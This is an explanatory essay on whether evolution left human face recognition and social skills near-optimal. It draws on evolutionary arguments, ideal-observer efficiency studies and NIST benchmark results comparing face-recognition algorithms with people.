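# Are human cognitive abilities near-optimal, and how much room does that leave for AI?

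## The argument that evolution left little room for improvement

A human cognitive ability is near-optimal if it comes close to the best possible performance, which leaves little room for a machine to exceed it. Whether an ability is near-optimal depends on the goal, the environment and the limits on resources such as time and energy. For example, someone who plans a good route around six shops in a few seconds may be near-optimal at that task but very bad at planning six thousand deliveries.

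Computers overtook people at arithmetic long ago and beat the world chess champion in 1997, but evolution had not prepared people for either task. Recognising a face in a crowd, or noticing that a friend is annoyed, seems to be a different kind of ability. Most people do it without effort, and anyone who could not would have fared badly in a human group. If natural selection has already brought such abilities close to perfection, even a very advanced AI could do little better than humans at them. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala separates the question of how much more capable than humans AI could become from the question of how easily it could become so. The argument from evolution bears on both, because a skill that took millions of years to perfect might also be hard to match.

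The argument is about cognitive algorithms, the procedures by which a mind turns information into judgements or actions, and not about the speed or size of the hardware that runs them. A schoolchild and a computer can use much the same method for long multiplication and still differ a millionfold in speed. Someone can therefore think human algorithms are near-optimal and still accept that transistors switch faster than neurons fire.

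### The premises

Stated for faces and social skill, the argument is a reconstruction from scattered remarks, and not the published case of any one author. It has four steps:

1. For a very long time, people and their primate ancestors who recognised one another and handled one another well left more descendants than those who did not. Selection on these skills was both strong and long.
2. Strong selection over a long time produces near-optimal cognitive algorithms.
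3. Human algorithms for recognising faces and dealing with people are therefore near-optimal.
4. Nothing can beat the best possible algorithm, so AI can improve on humans at these tasks only slightly, or only by running on faster and larger hardware.

Examples that could support this argument are easy to find. The roboticist Rodney Brooks lists feats that people perform without effort. They follow the rhythm and intonation of a voice while filtering out background noise, they can tell over a telephone whether the caller is outdoors or driving, and they recognise people from a picture of a face less than 32 pixels on a side. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, credits evolution with packing the mind full of "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics". Neither Brooks nor Tooby claims here that humans have reached a ceiling. Ease is also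 poor evidence of a ceiling, since a skill can feel effortless simply because nobody notices the errors.

The premise that selection was strong and long-lasting is fairly easy to accept for social skill. Biologists who hold the social brain hypothesis think the demands of group life were the main reason primate brains grew large. The argument depends mostly on whether strong selection leads to near-optimal algorithms, and on whether "optimal" keeps the same meaning throughout.

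### Optimal for what?

Natural selection favors traits that increase reproduction, so an ability can be optimal in the sense that no available change to it would have left its owner with more descendants in the ancestral environment, the conditions under which selection shaped human abilities. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2008) describe that environment as mostly life in hunter-gatherer tribes on the African savannah, over at least the last 200,000 years. An ability that is optimal for reproduction may do its apparent task quite badly. Better memory, for example, takes energy that a hungry forager's body might have put to better use fighting infection.

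Under a stricter standard, which considers only performance on the task, an ability is optimal if no other algorithm could do the task better with a brain's energy, speed and memory. Cognitive scientists who study mental shortcuts this way call this resource rationality. The strictest standard is the best performance that the information in the task allows, regardless of the brain's limits. Researchers often calculate it with an ideal observer, a mathematical model that makes the best possible use of that information. Even this performance is limited, because no amount of thought can extract more from a small, noisy set of data than the data contain.

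In the travelling-salesman problem, the solver gets a set of points on a map and must find the shortest closed tour that visits them all. Ten points allow 181,440 tours and twenty allow about 60 million billion, so checking every tour soon becomes impossible. François Chollet reports in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that, in earlier experiments, people solved small, two-dimensional versions almost optimally, in time roughly proportional to the number of points. They relied on perceptual strategies that overlap with those used in navigation. They did poorly, often no better than random search, when there were very many points or the problem did not resemble navigation.

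People come close to the shortest possible tour on small puzzles, so no machine could improve on them by much, but large puzzles leave a great deal of room. The brain's small working memory could explain the shortfall on large puzzles, in which case people may still do as well as a brain can. That defence is harder to make for another of Chollet's examples. When experimenters ask instead for the longest tour, people do worse than the very simple rule of always moving to the farthest point not yet visited. Anyone could follow that rule by eye, so people could do better with a different algorithm and no extra brain tissue. Chollet sees the same pattern when the number of dimensions changes. People do very well at navigation and shape-packing in two dimensions, do much worse in three, and cannot cope with four. He attributes this to neural machinery that evolved for moving about on a surface.

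Arithmetic shows how far apart the standards can be. According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025), the brain runs on a fraction of a laptop's power and, starting from less than a gigabyte of DNA, masters everything from fine motor control to trigonometry. Yet multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes only a few million very simple steps, and a person could do fewer of these multiplications in a lifetime than the processor in a cheap smartphone can do in one second.

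Selection could at most have made face recognition or social judgement optimal for reproduction, but AI has little to gain only if these skills are close to the best possible without the brain's limits. Anyone making the argument must therefore show, for each skill, that greater accuracy kept improving reproduction almost up to the limit set by the available information, and that the brain had enough resources to reach that limit. Something like this seems to hold for small travelling-salesman puzzles, but it plainly fails for long multiplication. Face recognition and social judgement could fall anywhere between the two, and only measurement can establish where.

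### Tradeoffs and the local peak

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) made the general form of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that temperature, space and speed all have limits, so reason presumably has one too, and that people merely assume this limit is far above them. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" he asked, or only a short way below it. His case was that nobody had shown the opposite, and he offered no measurement that places humans near the top.

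Elsewhere in his essay, Kelly points out that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, and that calculators and search engines already outperform people at arithmetic and memory. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that no mind can be the best in all of them: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." In his view, the human mind occupies one corner of a vast space of possible minds. This is an argument against a machine that is better at everything, but it gives no particular reason to think that humans are the best in any one dimension, including faces and friendships.

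The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2017), in *superintelligence is a free lunch*, made the tradeoff argument more precise by starting from the No Free Lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. The theorems show that an algorithm that does better on one class of problems does worse on another. Suppose, for example, that a program must predict the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and every continuation is equally likely. Any rule will be right half the time on average. A rule that predicts patterns will continue beats that average on strings where they do, and falls short of it by the same amount on strings where they don't.

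The theorem depends on giving every possible problem equal weight. As Chollet notes, the tasks that matter in a universe with particular laws of physics are a special selection, and one algorithm can do better than chance across all of them. Hoel recognized this difficulty and instead proposed a looser "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, learning and engineering, which he defended by analogy. One can define an organism that is fitter than every living thing in every environment, tougher than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal known for surviving extreme conditions), quicker to divide than bacteria and a better hunter than a pack of orcas, but nobody could build it. Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, tells funny stories, bluffs at poker and factors huge numbers. He also cited work by Julian Togelius in which no single game-playing program did well across a range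 of computer games.

That last piece of evidence has not held up well, as Hoel has partly acknowledged. In a later note to the essay, he accepted that individual AI systems now do well at many tasks without switching between separate modules, and said he expects to see AI of human-level generality in his lifetime. He still regards superintelligence in the full sense as impossible.

Probably the best short reply is in a reader's comment beneath Hoel's essay. Tradeoffs bind only at the boundary of what is possible, where improving in one respect requires getting worse in another. A mind well inside that boundary can improve at many things at once. Humans outperform lizards at a huge variety of problems, and no theorem prevented that. We can also know that a limit exists without knowing how far away it is. Nothing travels faster than light, but machines can still be very fast by human standards.

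A blogger who writes as Kaura argued in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that humans are well inside the boundary. Evolution has left the brain "on a very local hilltop", a design that any small change makes worse but a large change might greatly improve. Kaura's physical evidence is that cortical neurons are already almost as small as they can be before random openings of their ion channels make them misfire, that long nerve fibres carry signals slowly, and that a bigger brain would run into problems of energy, heat and childbirth. These are limits of biology that a computer need not share. They also lend some support to the other side, since a neuron close to its minimum reliable size is a well-optimised part. If these facts are right, the brain may be near-optimal for a brain, but machines on different hardware could still surpass it.

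Kaura goes further, arguing that selection rewarded getting by in a group, where being likeable and relying on other people's cleverness could help more than thinking well, rather than predicting and changing the world on a large scale. A machine that doesn't need to maintain a body or compete for a mate can give up those functions in exchange for something else. This is a good reply to the claim that human intelligence in general is near a maximum, but it barely weakens the argument about social skill, because Kaura grants that selection rewarded success in social life.

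Kaura also denies that human abilities trade off against one another much. Hoel imagined them as sliders, mostly coupled so that raising one lowers others, but real people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. This correlation is solid, but it does not refute tradeoffs. Families with large houses also tend to have expensive cars because some families have more to spend, even though each pound can go to only one of the two. Differences in overall health or brain quality could hide tradeoffs between abilities in the same way.

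Debates about AI risk often depend on whether a practical upper limit to intelligence lies not far above the human level. If it does, an AI that improves itself will soon reach that limit. There are two different arguments that it does. The first is that physics or computation might impose such a limit, though neither Kelly nor Hoel has direct evidence for this. The second is that minds might not be comparable on a single scale, as Kelly holds, in which case "far above us" has no clear meaning. The second argument offers little reassurance, because a collection of systems that each beat humans at forecasting, engineering or persuasion would matter just as much, however we describe their intelligence as a whole.

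### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg offer a way to examine such claims one trait at a time. Writing about the enhancement of humans by drugs, genes and similar means, they ask why, if a proposed change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved it. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They compare evolution to a great engineer, and people who try to enhance humans to a mediocre mechanic who should hesitate to touch the engineer's work. A good answer to the challenge explains why the enhancement might work anyway, and they sort such answers into three categories.

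First, the tradeoffs have changed, because evolution balanced benefits against drawbacks for an environment people no longer live in. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and around 60 per cent in newborns. When food was scarce, every addition to the brain competed for energy with muscles, gut and immune system, whereas a modern office worker could supply a brain that used more energy by eating slightly more. Childbirth also limited the size of a newborn's head, because walking upright constrains the size of the birth canal. More growth after birth would have got round this, but would have made childhood longer and riskier. Caesarean sections and safer childhoods have loosened both constraints within a few generations, far too recently for brains to have evolved in response.

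Demands have changed as well as resources. Nobody needed to read until about 5,500 years ago, and hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. Attention that shifted to every movement at the edge of vision helped people avoid predators, but it now makes it harder to concentrate on tasks such as filling in a tax return.

Bostrom and Sandberg's second answer is value discordance, meaning that evolution's standard of success differs from ours. Contraception is a failure by the standard of reproduction, but many people value it. Greater mathematical talent might improve a person's life without giving them more descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone using this answer should be able to name the effect by which the change would have reduced reproduction. If they can't, the change may have an unpleasant side effect that nobody has thought of.

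They use the term "evolutionary restrictions" for improvements that natural selection could not make even though they would have helped. Living cells cannot make some materials, so no animal has diamond teeth or silicon chips beside its neurons. Other designs are stuck because every small change makes them worse, even though a larger change would be an improvement. The human appendix is prone to dangerous infection, and people would probably have been fitter without one. But a slightly smaller appendix gets infected more often, so selection cannot eliminate it in small steps, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once.

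Selection is also slow. If each copy of a gene variant raises reproductive success by a fraction s, the ratio of the variant to its alternatives grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation. To go from 0.01 per cent of the population to 50 per cent, the ratio must rise 9,999-fold, which takes about ln(9,999)/s, or 9.2/s, generations. That is 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years each, for an advantage of 0.1 per cent, and 92 generations, or 2,300 years, for an advantage of 10 per cent. These figures come from Bostrom and Sandberg, who describe the mutation as recessive. However, the numbers fit a variant that helps in a single copy, and a recessive one would spread far more slowly while it was rare.

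A variant with the small advantage would thus have needed longer than the 200,000 years that Bostrom and Sandberg set as a minimum for the human ancestral environment. The small advantage may be the more typical one. A review they cite found that selection in the wild is weak for most traits and most species. They add that the selection differential on human brain weight was only 0.0004 per generation during the Pleistocene, when the brain was growing rapidly. The claim that selection was "strong and long" therefore needs an argument even for a trait as important as the brain. Selection on social skill had more time to act, because primates lived in groups long before humans existed.

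Social skills also adapt to an environment made up largely of other people, who adapt in return. Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution to a runner who may never reach a peak because the slopes keep moving. Better liars create pressure for better lie detectors, and vice versa. Such a contest keeps selection strong, which supports the argument for near-optimality. But it rewards being better than one's neighbours, and a whole population can stay far below what is possible as long as nobody pulls ahead. Bostrom and Sandberg use peacocks' tails as an example of where this can lead. No individual bird can give up its tail without losing out, even though a less burdensome signal would serve the species better.

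### Which answers apply to a machine

The challenge loses some of its force when the proposal is to build a separate machine rather than alter the brain. For Bostrom and Sandberg, part of that force comes from the danger of meddling with an organism that nobody fully understands. An engineer who trains a face-recognition system does not risk disrupting anyone's sleep or immune response. But the challenge still implies that if a long search by natural selection failed to find anything better, engineers should not expect to do so quickly.

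The argument from changed tradeoffs applies fully to machines, because the birth canal doesn't limit their size and their owners can buy more electricity. As *plenty of room above us* points out, skull size and metabolism constrain the brain, whereas an AI could fill a building or a city. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* also lists greater serial and parallel speed as advantages of a digital mind, along with the ability to copy itself and improve its own algorithms. However, a system that beats people by using a thousand times the energy may have a worse cognitive algorithm than theirs, though that may not help the people who have to compete with it.

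Value discordance applies to some abilities more than others. People want machines that forecast events decades away or check long proofs. Neither ability helped our ancestors reproduce, so the case that machines could exceed humans at them is strong. With faces and social judgement, evolution selected for much the same abilities that the machine's builders want, since telling people apart is still useful. Bostrom and Sandberg say that this answer gives no help where the goals match perfectly. Value discordance is therefore a weak objection to the claim that evolution left little room for improvement in recognising faces and in social skill, and defenders of that claim mainly have to address the other two answers.

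One restriction on evolution, the lack of suitable materials, clearly does not apply to machines. Bostrom and Sandberg give high-performance silicon chips as an example of something evolution could not make. But they add that the challenge still applies if evolution could have reached the same result by other means. Neurons can recognise faces, so any advantage a chip has at that task must come from something neurons cannot supply, such as exact storage of millions of images.

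Local peaks and slow progress affect machines in a different form. A designer can scrap an architecture and start again, which no lineage of animals can do. But engineers train today's AI systems by gradient descent rather than designing them part by part. Gradient descent improves a network through many small adjustments, so it can also miss distant peaks. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025) argues that we should not expect gradient descent to find the solutions that evolution found. If so, machines may have different strengths and weaknesses from humans, and we can learn little about their limits from human performance. Kelly thinks that truly human thought may run well only on human-like tissue. Kaura replies that even if Kelly is right, a machine does not have to think like a human to get the same things done.

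### Differences among people, and drugs that help

If the human mind were at a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse, blunt interference with it should almost always do harm. Yet people with nearly the same brain design differ widely in ability, and simple drugs sometimes improve performance. Both facts suggest that small changes to the design could improve it.

Differences in ability among people are weaker evidence than they seem that evolution left room for improvement. Katja Grace (2015) explained why in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, while arguing against the idea that AI will quickly pass the whole range of human ability because the least and most capable brains are so alike. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that share a design, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Similarly, clever people may be better instances of a design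 that everyone shares, and harmful mutations could account for much of the variation. Selection removes such mutations, but new ones keep arising, so people would still differ in ability however good the design was.

A rough calculation shows how selection can leave each person with several harmful gene variants that affect the brain. If a harmful variant of a gene arises at a rate μ per generation, and selection removes a fraction s of the existing copies each generation, its frequency settles at about μ/s. With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 and selection removing 1 per cent of copies, that frequency is 1 in 1,000. If 5,000 genes that affect the brain had such variants, each person, with two copies of every gene, would carry ten on average, and most people would carry between seven and thirteen. These numbers are only illustrative, but none is extreme.

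Tradeoffs can also preserve genetic variation. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of sickle-cell disease, where one copy of a gene variant protects against malaria but two copies cause severe anaemia, so selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population. A variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age, but also reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing brain. One would expect such variation at an optimum for reproduction.

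Differences among people therefore do not refute the claim that the human design is at a peak. But if mutations hold most people below what that design allows, the average person is not near-optimal even for a brain. The best performers give a better idea of what brains can do, so anyone who calls a human skill near-optimal has to specify which people they mean.

The evidence from drugs needs similar care. Caffeine and modafinil keep people awake, and doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention disorders, while some healthy people take it to concentrate. Several studies that Bostrom and Sandberg cite found that raising blood glucose improves performance on demanding mental tasks. Glucose is fuel, so this result shows that the brain does better with more energy, which is another case of changed tradeoffs. The study they cite on wakefulness tested stimulants on sleep-deprived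 aviators, so it doesn't show that the drugs would lift a rested pilot above normal performance. Sleep also has functions besides saving energy, and a drug that shortens it may do harm that no short test would reveal. Mice that geneticists engineered for better memory were also more sensitive to pain, which would have been a disadvantage in the wild.

Kaura adds the case of savants, people with one extraordinary ability, who sometimes acquire it through a brain injury and do not always show a matching loss elsewhere. Kaura reads this as a lucky jump to a higher peak that gradual evolution would have missed, but admits that brain injuries overwhelmingly do harm. Rare successes among many failures are roughly what we would expect if human brains are near a peak that is not the highest one.

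These findings bear on the claim that a brain already does each task as well as a brain can. If a drug makes a rested and well-fed person better at some task, the same tissue was capable of more, at least temporarily. The findings don't contradict the claim that human abilities were optimal for reproduction, because a drug or an injury can improve one task while impairing other functions.

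## Face recognition

Recognising a face means judging that it belongs to someone seen before. Face matching is the related task of judging whether two images show the same person, much as a border officer compares a traveller with a passport photo. The argument from evolution seems most natural for face recognition, which is also unusually easy to measure. Researchers have compared people with an ideal observer, with one another and with machines.

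### Signs of close tuning

Several regions of the human visual cortex respond more strongly to faces than to other things. *The functional neuroanatomy of face perception* (a 2018 review) describes how these regions concentrate on the centre of gaze, increasingly so from one region to the next along the processing path. Almost every patch of tissue in them responds to an area of the visual field that includes the point the person is looking at. Monkeys have a similar chain of face regions.

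Behrmann and Avidan (2022), in *Face perception*, reviewed species from honeybees to humans and concluded that the sophistication of an animal's face perception depends largely on its surroundings and social life, and not on its place in the evolutionary tree. Some paper wasps can tell one another's faces apart. This supports the premise that selection acts on face recognition in species where it matters. However, specialisation is weak evidence that an ability is near its limit, because nobody supposes that a wasp, with its tiny brain, recognises faces nearly as well as possible.

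Eye movements provide more direct evidence of tuning. The eye sees fine detail only in a small central area, the fovea, so anyone looking at a face has to choose which part to see sharply. Peterson and Eckstein (2012), in *Looking just below the eyes is optimal across face recognition tasks*, built an ideal observer whose image also gets blurrier away from the point of gaze. It did best when it looked just below the eyes, which is where people look. A model that ignored the fovea and chose the most informative patch of the face predicted the wrong place, as did one that aimed for the centre of the face.

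According to UCSB's own account, *To Get the Best Look at a Person's Face, Look Just Below the Eyes*, people were worse at judging identity, emotion and gender when the experimenters told them to look at the forehead or the mouth. *A preference to look closer to the eyes is associated with a position-invariant face neural code* (2023) notes that about 90 per cent of people prefer to look just below the eyes, and about 10 per cent look nearer the mouth. The experiments don't show whether this habit evolved or whether each person learns it from years of looking at faces.

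People also seem to rely on roughly the right features. *Facial feature representations in visual working memory* (2025) compares the weight that people give to each part of a remembered face with the weight that a statistically optimal classifier gives it. The weights were largely similar, and the eyes had the most weight in both, though people gave them somewhat more than the classifier did.

*How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) estimates that people know about 5,000 faces. In the study, 25 students spent an hour listing people they had met and whose faces they could picture, and another hour listing famous faces. They averaged 362 and 290. Their pace slowed steadily, and Jenkins and colleagues projected that with unlimited time they would have reached 549 and 395, or 944 in total.

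People can recognise many faces that they fail to think of, so the students also looked at two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures. They recognised 4.62 of these famous faces for every one they had listed. Scaling up the total by that ratio gave an average of 4,240 known faces, which Jenkins and colleagues rounded to 5,000 because they claimed only the right order of magnitude. Every participant's estimate fell between 1,000 and 10,000.

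For most of human history, people lived in groups of under a hundred, so a memory for thousands of faces is far larger than one group required. This counts slightly against the idea that selection matched the ability closely to its use. Perhaps a brain that can learn a hundred faces can learn thousands with few extra resources. The estimate measures how many faces people know, not how well they can tell faces apart.

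### How much of the information people use

Researchers can measure how well people tell faces apart by comparing their performance with an ideal observer's. Suppose a screen shows one of two faces, A or B, through random visual noise like the static on an old television. The noise differs each time, so the evidence for B varies too. Over many showings, the evidence forms one bell curve when the face is A and another, with a higher average, when the face is B. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the viewer can only guess, while at 4 they hardly overlap.

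A viewer's d′ follows from the proportion of correct answers. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, give the rule for a viewer with no bias towards either answer:

proportion correct = Φ(d′/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre. Efficiency then compares the person with the ideal observer on the same images:

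efficiency = (human d′ / ideal d′)²

Suppose a person gets 69.1 per cent right and the ideal observer gets 97.7 per cent. The proportion correct is Φ(d′/2). Since Φ(0.5) is 0.691 and Φ(2) is 0.977, the person's d′ is 1 and the ideal observer's is 4. Efficiency is (1/4)², or 6.25 per cent. The ratio is squared because d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent glimpses. With one-sixteenth of the glimpses, the ideal observer's d′ would fall from 4 to 1, so the person has in effect used one-sixteenth of the evidence.

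In *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999) made the first such measurement for identifying faces. They photographed ten people with neutral expressions and cropped the pictures to an oval to remove hair and ears as clues. The human observers were six members of the laboratory who knew all ten people well. They saw a face in flickering noise for less than half a second, then picked it out from ten small pictures. The ideal observer compared the noisy image with exact copies of all ten photographs and chose the best match.

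Gold and colleagues varied the contrast to find how much signal energy a human and the ideal observer each needed to get 67 per cent right. They defined efficiency as the ideal observer's energy divided by the human's. Energy is proportional to the square of contrast, so this definition agrees with the formula above as long as d′ rises in proportion to contrast. For faces, efficiency was between about 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, a person needs a hundred times the energy, or ten times the contrast, that the ideal observer needs.

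The observers knew these faces, so unfamiliarity can't explain the result. They were also about as efficient with letters of the alphabet, which are too recent for humans to have evolved to read them. When Gold and colleagues replaced the flickering noise with a still pattern, efficiency for letters rose as high as 8 per cent, while efficiency for faces did not change. When they filtered the images to leave only a narrow band of detail, the two people tested could still identify letters in almost every band, but failed with faces in most of them. The ideal observer identified both in every band, so the filtered images still contained enough information to do so.

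Measured efficiency is often higher on other tasks. *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low-pass filtered objects* (Braje, Tjan and Legge, 1995) lists earlier measurements of 25 per cent for judging whether a pattern is symmetrical and 60 per cent for estimating the average of a scatter plot. It also lists 42 per cent for letters, whereas Gold and colleagues found about 1 per cent for letters in flickering noise, so efficiency evidently depends heavily on the images and the noise. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, and in Gold's experiment faces had no advantage.

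The comparison with the ideal observer may be unfair to people, because the ideal observer held exact copies of ten photographs, whereas a real visual system has to recognise faces from angles it has never seen. Pachai, Sekuler and Bennett (2013), in *Sensitivity to Information Conveyed by Horizontal Contours is Correlated with Face Identification Accuracy*, partly addressed this by varying the angle of each face from trial to trial, and the efficiency of their 32 observers was still low. However, their ideal observer had copies of every view, so the comparison may still be somewhat unfair. A low score in visual noise also doesn't show that people are bad at recognising a friend in daylight.

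Pachai and colleagues did find clear signs that human vision is tuned to upright faces. An upside-down face contains the same information as an upright one, but when the researchers masked part of that information with extra noise, people were between four and ten times as efficient with upright faces. Much of what distinguishes one face from another lies in horizontal structure, such as the lines of the eyes and eyebrows. People relied on this structure more with upright faces, and those who relied on it most could identify faces at the lowest contrast. Yet even with upright faces, people used less of this horizontal information than they could have, and their performance was still far from the best possible.

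Comparing people with an ideal observer measures how far they fall short of optimal performance, but not how easily a machine could do better. Deep neural networks, which modern face recognition systems use, can be very inefficient by this measure. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* reports an efficiency of about 0.007 per cent for networks that classified objects in noise. To find out whether machines recognize faces better than people do, we have to test them on faces.

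### Familiar faces and strangers

People also make many mistakes with clear photographs when the face belongs to a stranger. In *The Glasgow Face Matching Test* (2010), Burton, White and McNeill presented pairs of full-face photographs taken with different cameras and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. People average about 81 per cent correct on the short version, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Scores correlated more strongly with skill at matching objects than with memory for faces, which suggests that people may compare strangers' faces much as they compare any two pictures.

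Professionals can also be bad at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers checked photographs against people standing in front of them, and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students, and longer experience did not help, although a few officers were very accurate.

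A new haircut or bad lighting hardly affects our ability to recognize people we know, probably because we have seen them often enough to learn how their faces vary. Images of the same face can differ greatly depending on the light, the camera, the expression and the person's age, and two people can look alike in a particular pair of pictures. A viewer who has only one photograph of a stranger therefore has to guess whether a second photograph looks different because of the camera or because it shows someone else.

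Familiarity seems to come in degrees. In the test with public figures, Jenkins's students recognised about 1,145 people from the first photograph and 1,211 from the second, but only 775 from both. When a student claimed to know a face in one photograph, about a third of the time they did not claim to know it in the other. Some of those claims were no doubt mistakes, but the students probably knew many of the faces only slightly.

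During human evolution, foragers had to recognise the members of their band, their relatives and some neighbours, and had years of close contact in which to learn their faces. They could recognise an outsider by noticing that the face was not one of these. They had no photographs, and probably had few occasions to decide whether two views of unfamiliar faces showed the same person. If selection made people good at recognising familiar faces, matching strangers' faces may be a different task to which the same abilities are poorly suited.

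People also differ widely in this ability. Super-recognisers identify unfamiliar faces extraordinarily well without special training. Nautilus' *Human Super-Recognizers See Faces Better Than AI* reports that police forces in London, Berlin and Queensland have recruited them. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, are at the other extreme.

Genes account for much of the difference between people in face recognition ability. Wilmer and colleagues (2010), in *Human face recognition ability is specific and highly heritable*, gave a face memory test to twins. Scores correlated at 0.70 between identical twins and at 0.29 between fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Doubling the gap between these correlations gives 0.82, a standard rough estimate of heritability, the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences. But identical twins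 share all their genes and their scores still correlate at only 0.70, so the true figure is more likely around 0.7 or below.

Strong selection for a skill tends to use up the genetic variation in it, because better variants replace worse ones. Harmful mutations maintain some variation, but a heavy load of them throughout the brain might be expected to lower many abilities together. Wilmer and colleagues found only low correlations between memory for faces and memory for words or abstract images, which a general load of that kind does not explain well. Mutations in genes that matter mainly for faces could explain the low correlations, as could weak selection beyond a certain level of skill. In a band of eighty people who see each other every day, an average recogniser makes almost no mistakes, so a super-recogniser would gain very little.

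### Machines overtake the average person

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) compares people and algorithms on the same hard face-matching test. Professional facial examiners and super-recognisers did better than students and fingerprint examiners. The four algorithms, from 2015 to 2017, all scored within the human range, and each generation improved on the last. The newest did better than the typical facial examiner.

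That test used pairs of pictures, so a machine's speed and storage gave it no advantage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs much larger tests, in which an algorithm searches for one face in a gallery of millions. The algorithm can miss a person who is in the gallery, or it can return somebody else when the person is not there, which is a false positive. Developers can change how similar two faces must be to count as a match, but this reduces one error and increases the other, so a miss rate means little without the false-positive rate.

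In 2023 the French company Idemia achieved 99.88 per cent correct matches, a miss rate of 0.12 per cent, in the police-photograph test with 12 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave a miss rate of 0.15 per cent for the Japanese company NEC, at a setting where one search in a thousand produces a false positive.

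These rates are more impressive than they look, because each search of a gallery of 12 million people has 12 million chances of a false match. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N test categories* reports results at a false-positive rate of three searches in a thousand. If the comparisons were independent, the false-match rate for each one would have to be about 0.003 divided by 12 million, or one in 4 billion. Passport officers accepted one wrong photograph in seven. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most random pairs of people look nothing alike, whereas an impostor would choose a passport with some resemblance, though a gallery of 12 million also contains many lookalikes.

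The newest result comes from the developer IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which announced in August that its algorithm had come first in all of NIST's police-photograph tests, including the one with 12 million people. It also reported more than 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 entry in a test with visa and border photographs. Companies tend to publicise their best results, and the announcement gives rankings rather than error rates. Still, so large a reduction within a year suggests that machines had not yet reached their own limit on border images.

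Research outside the industry supports the same conclusion. *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (University of Notre Dame, July 2026) describes a comparison of commercial and open-source systems with 4,000 people. Ahmed Abbasi, one of the researchers, said that the top systems now equal the best human experts, and that by that standard a large part of the population is not very good at recognising faces. The experiment mainly compared people's and machines' judgements of how similar faces were, so it is better evidence that good human recognisers and good machines make similar judgements than that they are equally accurate.

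At most part of this lead comes from a better algorithm. Machines can search a gallery of 12 million faces because of their speed and memory. A person who spent one second on each face would need 417 eight-hour days, whatever method they used. Speed and memory don't explain why an algorithm judged single pairs of photographs better than a typical examiner, but experience may explain part of it. Developers can train a system on millions of different people, while a person knows about 5,000. A human brain with experience of millions of faces might do as well as the algorithm, or better, but no human can get that much experience.

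### Poor images and unfamiliar groups

Machines do best with good photographs taken from the front. NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. For at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came first in the list of candidates, but with a similarity score too low for the software to tell a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide. NIST tested the effect of ageing separately by searching a gallery of 3 million with photographs taken up to 18 years after the originals (NIST, 2021).

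Side views were much harder. In 2020 Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* reported that the company's algorithm, one of the best at the time, missed 39 per cent of people when matching a profile to a frontal photograph with one false positive per thousand searches. NIST said the best algorithms were then about as good with profiles as the leading systems of 2010 had been with frontal photographs.

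The 2023 Nautilus article makes the strongest recent claim for human superiority. In it, James Dunn, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, said that super-recognisers beat AI on images that are blurred, pixelated or taken outdoors in changing light, for example when looking for one person in low-resolution footage of a crowd. He did not know why AI had failed to catch up. The article also cites error rates of 48 to 62 per cent for eight commercial systems in one analysis, and 0.2 per cent for the best algorithms in NIST's 2019 review. Much of that gap must come from the choice of systems and images. Algorithms have improved since, though Dunn's claim may still hold for some kinds of footage. Because it concerned exceptional people, it gives little support to the idea that ordinary people are near a ceiling.

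People are also worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups they seldom meet, which psychologists call the other-race effect. White super-recognisers who have had little contact with Black people show it too. They recognise Black faces better than the average person does, but less well than they recognise white faces. Dunn says that the effect disappears in Australian students of Asian descent who grew up in mostly white communities. This suggests that people evolved an ability to learn faces, and that their surroundings then shape it.

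AI systems have a similar weakness for a similar reason. Abbasi and his colleagues found that the systems were less accurate on faces of races that were rare in their training data, and often disagreed with one another. Idemia says its newest algorithm is in the top tier for fairness in false positives. Adding more varied faces to a training set is easier than changing which faces a person sees growing up.

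### People and machines together

Phillips and colleagues also tested whether people and machines do better together. They averaged the ratings that different judges gave to the same pair of faces. Averaging several facial examiners' ratings improved accuracy a good deal, and combining one examiner with the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners.

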